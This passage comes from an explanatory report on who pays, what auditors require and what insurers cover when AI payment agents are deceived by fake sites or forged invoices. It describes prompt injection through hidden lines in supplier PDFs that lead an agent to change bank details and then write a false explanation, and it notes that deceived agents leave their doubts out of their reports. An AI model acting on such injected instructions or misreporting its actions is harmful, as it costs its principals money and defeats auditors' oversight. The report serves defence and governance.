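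### When a customer's own agent pays a fraudster

Suppose the customer asks her own agent to buy a $900 table. It finds a fake copy of the furniture maker's website and pays the fraudster from her bank account. Who bears the loss depends on where she lives and on whether her agent made the payment, as here, or the fraudster got her login and made it himself.

| | Her agent makes the payment | The fraudster uses her login |
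|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably the customer | Mostly the bank, if she reports it promptly |
| Britain | Unclear; the banks, if deceiving her agent counts as deceiving her | Mostly the bank, unless she was grossly negligent |
| European Union | The customer if she authorised the payment, but it is unclear what counts | Mostly the bank, unless she was grossly negligent |

#### The United States

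Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, protects people against unauthorised payments. The Code of Federal Regulations (*12 C.F.R. Part 205*) defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer makes without actual authority and that brings her no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave access to, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting them. Under this exclusion, the official interpretation (*12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*) makes her fully liable for transfers by, for example, a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority she granted.

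*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same rule to software. A user who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what it does with them, unless she had told the bank that she was withdrawing access or the bank broke its own security procedures. Goodwin considers this largely settled and sees more uncertainty in disputes between users and the platforms that make payments for them. But Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services attorneys think agents could test the limits of consumer protection law. One possible argument is that the exception covers a "person" to whom the consumer gave access, and an AI agent is not a person.

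If the fraudster tricks the agent into revealing her login and makes the transfer himself, she has a much better claim, because she never gave him access. Her liability is normally limited to $50 if she reports the transfer promptly. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) explains that the bank typically has ten business days to reach a preliminary decision and 45 days to resolve the matter. She may therefore lose $50 or $900 depending on who sent the payment, and she may be unable to find out who did.

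Some agent providers may have duties like a bank's. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* classify anyone who issues an access device, such as a card or code, and agrees to provide a consumer with electronic transfers as a financial institution. A developer that gives its agent's users a payment card might qualify, but one whose agent uses the customer's bank login probably would not.

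#### Britain and the European Union

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which someone is deceived into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost of refunds, up to £85,000 per claim. The rules protect consumers and very small businesses, but they describe a fraudster who deceives the customer, not one who deceives only her AI agent. If her agent was deceived, the customer could argue that this amounts to deceiving her. Her bank could reply that she was grossly negligent to give the agent her login.

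In the EU, a bank must refund a payment the customer did not authorise if she reports it within 13 months, though in some cases she bears up to €50 of the loss. She loses this protection if she was grossly negligent. If a fake website deceived her agent and she approved the payment herself as a result, she generally has no right to a refund. If she only told the agent to "buy a table", it is unclear whether she authorised the payment it made.

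The EU also requires strong customer authentication, which means confirming a payment with two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. If the bank did not require this, it usually bears the loss, unless the customer acted fraudulently. An agent that can pass both checks without the customer is convenient, but it may therefore weaken the customer's claim against the bank. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* notes that the EU's planned payment rules would also divide fraud losses between payment firms partly according to their fraud controls.

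The Asia-Pacific region also has no agreed standard for who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate, according to an industry association cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*.

### Banks' terms for agents

American banks have started to set out in their contracts who is responsible for what AI agents do. Faisal (2026) reports in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* that under the bank's new terms, which took effect on November 24, 2026, it treats every instruction from a customer's AI agent as the customer's own, even if someone has manipulated the agent with prompt injection. The bank does not check what agents do. Customers must also keep evidence that they have withdrawn an agent's access, and they remain responsible until they notify the bank.

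Some banks have restricted agents or shifted responsibility to customers. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents that use customers' logins, PNC restricted unauthorised AI payments, and Citibank now treats an agent's transactions as approved by the customer.

A bank's terms cannot remove a consumer's rights under federal law, and Wells Fargo's liability provisions apply only "subject to applicable law or regulation". But Regulation E already leaves a customer liable when someone she gave access to does more than she authorized, so the terms may change less than they appear to. Business customers are worse off, because Regulation E does not cover their accounts. If the furniture maker's invoice agent pays a fraudster, the company should assume it will bear the loss.

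Banks have a reasonable argument for these terms. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A signed mandate could give the bank some of that missing information. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, thinks AI developers should bear responsibility for accidents too. Developers can do more than customers to make an agent harder to deceive, and banks are better able to delay a suspicious transfer. If customers bear the whole loss, developers and banks have little reason to take these precautions.

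Banks also have commercial reasons to keep outside agents away. Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that several banks are building their own AI assistants. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that an economist at the investment firm Apollo warned that agents could move idle cash into accounts that pay more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year.

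Regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions on agents, according to Albu, but officials also think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7, 2026 that regulators were examining banks' liability policies for agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking into whether major banks were unfairly shifting agent losses to customers. An examination does not change who pays, so customers should plan on the current terms.

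### What the EU's Product Liability Directive adds

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and poor cybersecurity can make a product defective.

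The directive will rarely help someone whose agent has paid a fraudster. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not a purely financial loss such as the $900. It also doesn't cover a breach of privacy alone, so the customer whose address leaked could not use it. If an attacker deceived her agent into deleting her family photographs, she might be able to claim the cost of recovering them. The furniture maker could not claim for its own losses, because only individuals can.

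### Whether disclosure helps

Many customers expect somebody else to pay. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,026 American adults that SEON, which sells fraud prevention, published in November.

| Who should be responsible for a fraudulent transaction by an AI agent | Share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|
| The company behind the agent | 65% |
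| The customer | 14% |
| The merchant | 11% |
| The bank or card provider | 10% |

The question was about who should pay, so someone could choose developers while knowing that developers usually don't pay. The percentages also exclude people who answered "not sure". Even so, only one in seven chose the outcome that is most likely under Wells Fargo's terms and Goodwin's reading of Regulation E.

In SEON's survey, 68% of respondents used an agent for a personal task at least once a week, but 50% were uncomfortable with one using their card details for a purchase they had requested, and only 15% would share financial information. This is encouraging, since people seem to trust agents with some tasks and not others. It is harder to tell whether their trust is well calibrated. Among Boomers, 61% had little or no confidence that they could tell whether an agent's request for information or access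 was legitimate, compared with 28% of Millennials, but SEON did not test whether Millennials are better at it.

Telling customers about the risk should help in principle, but even an accurate notice can teach them little. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) begins by telling customers that they don't need to do anything, then lists AI agents second among nine changes. It says the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's own, but the corresponding passage in the agreement has no "may". A customer who read only the summary could easily miss that she might have to pay for her agent's mistakes.

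A general notice that "you are talking to an AI" would also do little against deception. The customer in the bunq test already knew she was using the bank's assistant. A more useful notice would list what the agent will never ask for, such as a password, and appear just before the customer has to decide. The furniture maker could tell customers that its agent never takes payment details in the chat, that a person must confirm any refund above $50, and how to reach that person.

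SEON also asked what would increase people's trust. Half chose human support if something went wrong, 42% the ability to reverse mistakes, and 39% strong identity verification, while 23% said nothing would. Being able to reverse mistakes also reduces what people can lose. A notice reduces the risk only if customers change what they do.

A company can test its notice before relying on it by showing it to some customers but not others. It could ask both groups who would bear the loss if the agent sent $900 to a fraudster, then see which tasks they are willing to give the agent. An effective notice would make customers more careful with payments but no less willing to ask about delivery times. If it made them equally wary of both, it would have lowered their trust without helping them judge when to trust the agent.

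## What auditors and regulators require

Auditors and regulators ask for evidence that an outsider can check, because an auditor has to satisfy people who will never see the agent at work, such as the company's lenders and shareholders. The finance director's confidence in the agent is not useful evidence, since she would be just as confident if someone had deceived it without her noticing.

### One disputed payment

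Suppose the packaging firm complains in April that the furniture maker never paid its March invoice for $8,400, but the furniture maker's books show that it did. The amount was above the agent's cap, so the agent prepared the payment and a clerk approved it. An auditor might investigate as follows.

1. She gets a statement directly from the bank, which shows that $8,400 left on March 12 and where it went.
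2. She compares that account with the supplier file. They match, but the file's history shows a different account until March 3.
3. She finds out which login made the change, and what request lay behind it.
4. She opens the original email and PDF, along with the text that the software passed to the model, which may include lines no person would see.
5. She checks what released the payment and what the clerk's screen showed.

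The bank statement alone can't settle the dispute. It would look the same whether a forged notice had deceived the agent, a dishonest clerk had changed the account, or the packaging firm had opened a new account and forgotten to check it. There is a different person to pursue for the money in each case, and only the other records can show which case it is.

| Question | Record needed | What it can reveal |
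|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The agent's own identity, model version, instructions and settings that day | The vendor replaced the model after the last tests |
| Under whose authority? | Who granted the access, with what limits and until when | The agent used access that should have expired |
| What did it read? | The original files, and the text as the model received it | A hidden instruction |
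| What did it do? | Every request to a tool, with its values and result | The account number came from the PDF |
| Which check allowed it? | The rule or person that released the payment, and what they saw | The screen hid the change of account |

COSO, an American body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes a framework that many companies use to design their financial controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) suggests logging a similar list of items for processes with a significant impact: prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, its settings and any plugins. COSO also recommends keeping documentation in proportion to the risk, so a $40 order for tape needs less than a change of bank details.

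#### Keeping the log honest

The agent should not write or edit the log, because a deceived agent could falsify it. Software outside the model has to do this. A company can also make later tampering visible by chaining the entries together. A hash function H turns any text into a short code that changes completely if one character changes. Each entry gets a code computed from its own text and the previous entry's code:

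h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

Altering the entry for March 3 changes its code and the code of every later entry. If the company sends the latest code to its auditor each week, the auditor can detect any later change to the entries that code covers. The codes can show only that an entry is unchanged, not that it was accurate when it was written.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of American public companies, already requires them to understand how a client received and processed electronic information from outside sources. They must also test either whether the client changed the information or the controls that prevent such changes. *Staff Guidance Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* explains this rule. An auditor will therefore still want a supplier's original PDF after an agent has entered its contents into a database.

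#### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

The auditor would need to verify the agent's explanation of why it changed the account. The explanation would probably be fluent, but it would come from the same model, perhaps after reading the same forged document. In the scam-website experiment, deceived agents often left their doubts out of their written responses. An attacker can also use a hidden instruction to tell an agent what to write afterwards. COSO advises companies to treat a model's outputs as "claims requiring validation".

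Auditors treat people in much the same way. Under the PCAOB's standards, asking a client's staff is not enough by itself, and evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is considered more reliable than evidence from inside the company.

The auditor would learn more from an experiment than from an interview. Single runs prove little because a model's responses vary, so a specialist could give the agent the same documents 20 times in a test system, then 20 more times without the suspicious line. If the agent changed the account in 15 runs with the line and in none without it, the line very probably caused the change. This test is possible only if the company kept the inputs and the vendor still offers the same model version.

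### When two checks are really one

Separation of duties fails if the same agent enters a payment and approves it, because a single hidden instruction can make it do both. Giving the agent two logins makes the records look better but adds no protection.

Two copies of the agent are only a little better. Suppose each check misses a forged invoice with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss it is

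p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two checks each miss 5% of forgeries and their misses are independent, 0.25% of forgeries, or one in 400, get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 2.6% get past both. If the correlation is 1, 5% do, because the second check catches nothing the first one missed.

COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models or checking them against a fixed algorithm. For bank details, the algorithm is the better choice because an attacker's arguments can't change its result. COSO also wants companies to have different people configure an AI system and approve its outputs. In its example of an agent that posts accounting entries automatically, several people have to approve any change to the confidence threshold above which the agent may post. Otherwise, whoever controls the threshold can bypass human review by lowering it, without altering any payment.

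An agent that assigns work can also break the separation of duties by accident. If it routes an urgent payment to whichever clerk is free, it may choose the clerk who entered the payment. COSO recommends simulating changes to such routing rules before they go live.

#### A human approver who relies on the agent

A person's signature is not always a second check. Under COSO's working definition, management "relies" on AI when it depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a financial control works. The company is relying on the agent if the clerk approves the $8,400 payment using only the agent's comparison of the documents, but not if she repeats the comparison herself, for every invoice or for a sample, and records what she did.

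The difference determines how much proof is needed. When a company relies on the agent, COSO expects it to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. An auditor may therefore treat the agent as the real control even if the company describes its process as "human-approved".

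### What a clean report covers

Vendors of invoice agents often show buyers an audit report or a certificate, but none of the usual audits or certifications tests how easily an outsider can deceive the agent.

| Document | What the assessor examines | Does it test resistance to deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial-statement audit | Whether the accounts are free of material misstatement | No, though the auditor may test controls over payments |
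| SOC 2 report | A service provider's controls over security and, if it chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Only if the provider's controls include such tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether an organisation has a working system for managing its AI | No, though it should have assessed the risk |

A financial-statement audit can miss the disputed payment. Auditors look for errors large enough to matter to a reader of the accounts, and a common starting point for that threshold is 5% of pre-tax profit. If the furniture maker makes $1 million before tax, the threshold is $50,000, about six times the missing $8,400. If the company makes 6,000 payments a year and the auditor picks 60 at random, she has a 1% chance of picking the false one. The accounts are still wrong, because they show the packaging firm's bill as settled when the company probably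 still owes it.

A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on controls at a service provider, such as the agent's vendor. A Type 1 report covers the controls' design on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Customers should read the report's description of the system as well as the opinion. The description may leave out the AI company whose model the vendor uses, and it normally lists controls that the customer has to operate. If one of those is "review changes to bank details" and the furniture maker doesn't do it, the vendor's clean report gives no assurance that those changes are legitimate.

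ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI that covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and improvements. Certification applies to an organisation's management system rather than to a product. A certified vendor could in principle sell an agent that is easy to deceive, as long as the vendor had assessed that risk and followed its own procedures.

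A buyer who wants to know how easily attackers can deceive an agent should ask for separate test results that state the model version, the kinds of attack and the unit counted.

### Where the audit bodies stand

COSO comes closest to treating deception as an accounting matter. It lists susceptibility to prompt injection among the deficiencies that a company should evaluate for severity and cause, and suggests simulated attacks as one way to find them. Under this guidance, the furniture maker has a weakness to report and fix as soon as a test deceives its agent, even if no money is missing. But the guidance is only advice on applying COSO's frameworks. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes such guidance from the frameworks themselves, which set authoritative expectations.

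The PCAOB had not issued guidance on companies' AI agents by November 2026. Its public agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists planned staff guidance on how a company's use of "super intelligence", apparently the board's new term for AI, affects the audit. The staff are also planning a project on the fraud standard that may cover developments in technology. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board, which sets standards for audits of private American companies, is considering guidance on agents, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

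Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has published guidance on the AI tools that audit firms themselves use. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers only risks to audit quality and excludes cybersecurity risk. It does address misleading source documents and the risk that auditors defer too readily to an AI tool and fail to stop it when they should.

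An audit firm's agent may read the same forged PDF as the client's agent. A hidden line in it that led the client's agent to pay could also lead the auditor's agent to accept the payment as valid. Hinks (2026) reports in *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* that the FRC holds people accountable for the quality of an audit whatever tools they use.

### Binding duties and advice

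Companies often hear of laws, drafts and recommendations in the same breath. Only some of them create duties.

| Source | Status in December 2026 | What it means for a company using an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding since May 2018 | Limits on decisions about people that a machine makes alone |
| DORA | Binding on EU financial firms since January 17, 2025 | Manage, test and report technology risks, including suppliers' |
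| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Law, but not applicable until December 2, 2027 at the earliest | Human oversight, monitoring and logs |
| FINRA's rules | Binding on American brokerage firms | Supervise the work and keep records, whatever the technology |
| FINRA's papers on agents | Advice | Watch for agents that exceed their authority |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Limit agents' access and keep people accountable |
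| NIST's paper on agent identity | Draft | No duties |

#### The European Union

An amendment to the EU's AI Act entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* reports that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, and AI built into products that EU safety law covers has until August 2, 2028. A requirement to label AI-generated content in machine-readable form took effect on December 2, 2026.

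The delay postpones requirements that bear directly on deception. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign competent people to oversee them, to monitor them, and to keep their logs for at least six months. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles.

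The invoice agent probably wouldn't fall under these rules, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include hiring and evaluating staff, so if the furniture maker used an AI system to grade how well its clerks catch planted forgeries, that system would probably be high-risk.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human review. The right might apply when an agent refuses a customer a large refund, but it does not apply when an agent pays a packaging company.

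A decision may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person nominally approves it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when lenders drew strongly on it. An agent's recommended refusals could be treated similarly if a clerk confirms every one.

DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers banks such as bunq but not the furniture maker. It requires financial firms to report major technology incidents, control the risks from their suppliers and test their systems. Firms that the authorities select must also let testers imitate real attackers against their live systems, usually every three years. DORA does not mention prompt injection, but if an agent supports a critical function, such a test should include an attack on it. DORA is therefore the closest thing in this section to a binding requirement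 to test an agent against deception.

#### The United States and Singapore

FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, has written no special rules for agents. FINRA's *GenAI* explains that its existing rules, including Rule 3110, apply whatever technology a firm uses. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision, so a firm that lets an agent place trades must already supervise it. FINRA's annual report first discussed the risks of agents in its 2026 edition, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) lists some of these risks, including agents that act beyond their intended authority.

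Singapore's government launched its voluntary framework in January 2026. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company could therefore ignore the framework without penalty but still be legally accountable for a loss that following it might have prevented.

NIST, the American standards agency, is working on how agents should identify themselves. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to build example systems from existing identity standards. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, one aim is to trace each action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority. This would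 answer the auditor's first two questions about the disputed payment. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). It is still a proposal, so a company that wants to trace actions this way has to build the system itself.

### Whether the warnings make a loss foreseeable

Non-binding guidance can still matter in court. In a negligence claim, the injured person usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Britain's NCSC warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never go away, COSO listed it as a control risk in February 2026, and the Five Eyes agencies published their guidance in May. A company that deploys an agent now would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen someone deceiving the agent. Blaming the fraudster is also a poor excuse, because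 the warnings were about that kind of crime.

Foreseeable harm is not automatically the company's fault. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American judge, Learned Hand, expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

B < P × L

In the earlier example, a $2,000 payment cap reduced the expected loss from $2,000 to $80 a month. Leaving out the cap looks careless if it would cost the company $300 a month in delays, but might be reasonable if it would cost $5,000. Courts seldom do this calculation, but they do ask whether an inexpensive precaution was available, and official guidance helps a claimant show that one was.

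The same warnings can help a careful company, because if the authorities accept that no defence stops every attack, one successful attack does not prove negligence. Any dispute would then be about the limits around the agent, such as its access, its cap and the checks on new accounts.

The furniture maker is mostly free to risk its own money, so foreseeability matters when someone else bears the loss or disputes who should. This question arose in a 2018 American case that involved no AI agent, *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford*. A hacker used a car dealer's email account to send false payment instructions, and the buyer, another dealer, wired him about $736,000. The appeal court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud. If the fraudster broke into the packaging firm's mailbox, the furniture maker could argue that the packaging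 firm was better placed to prevent the $8,400 fraud. That argument would be weak if the furniture maker's agent could change bank details without anyone calling the packaging firm.

Given official warnings, a court may well conclude that a company should have known its agent could fail, even if it never tested the agent. This weakens one reason for not testing, the worry that a report of a 2% failure rate would prove the company knew. A company that tested, set a cap and recorded its reasons also has evidence that it took care.

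### What insurers will pay for

Insurance policies used to say little about AI, so policyholders could argue that an ordinary policy covered AI-related losses. Insurers are now adding exclusions for AI. Fenwick's *End Silent AI Emerging AI Exclusions Coverage Fragmentation and Practical Implications* reports that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Carrier Management (2026).

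It is unclear how many policies contain the wording. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) stresses that it is optional, while InsuranceNewsNet's *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* cites industry estimates that a large majority of new commercial forms include it. The exclusion hardly matters for the disputed payment, because general liability insurance was never meant to replace money that a company sent to a fraudster. It would matter more if the agent gave a customer dangerous instructions for assembling a bunk bed.

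The insurer Berkley has written a much broader exclusion. According to Rough Notes' *AI Exclusions*, its targets include promises made by a chatbot, inadequate AI training or procedures, and failure to detect AI content from a third party. The first would exclude a case like Air Canada's. The last might exclude the loss from an invoice a fraudster forged with AI, even if a human clerk paid it.

A company that loses money through a deceived agent would probably claim on its cyber or crime policy, but neither is certain to cover the loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, an opinion piece, points out that cyber policies are written for break-ins. An agent that acts on a forged email uses valid credentials, so nobody has broken in. Even if a policy pays, a $5 million limit may shrink to $500,000 for AI claims. Crime policies often cover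 payments that a fraudster tricks an employee into making, so the company should ask its insurer in writing whether an agent counts as an employee.

PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that stand-alone AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Premiums vary so widely partly because insurers have almost no record of past losses to price from. Some policies exclude failures that hit many customers at once, partly because copies of the same agent tend to fail together.

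The furniture maker can roughly estimate a fair price for insurance. Without a payment cap, it expects to lose $24,000 a year, and an insurer that pays out 60 cents of each dollar it collects would charge $40,000. With the $2,000 cap, the expected loss is $960 and the premium $1,600. If the policy also made the company bear the first $5,000 of each claim, the insurer would pay nothing for the loss of a single capped payment. Insurance is more useful to the company against a leak of its customers' data, which a payment cap doesn't limit.
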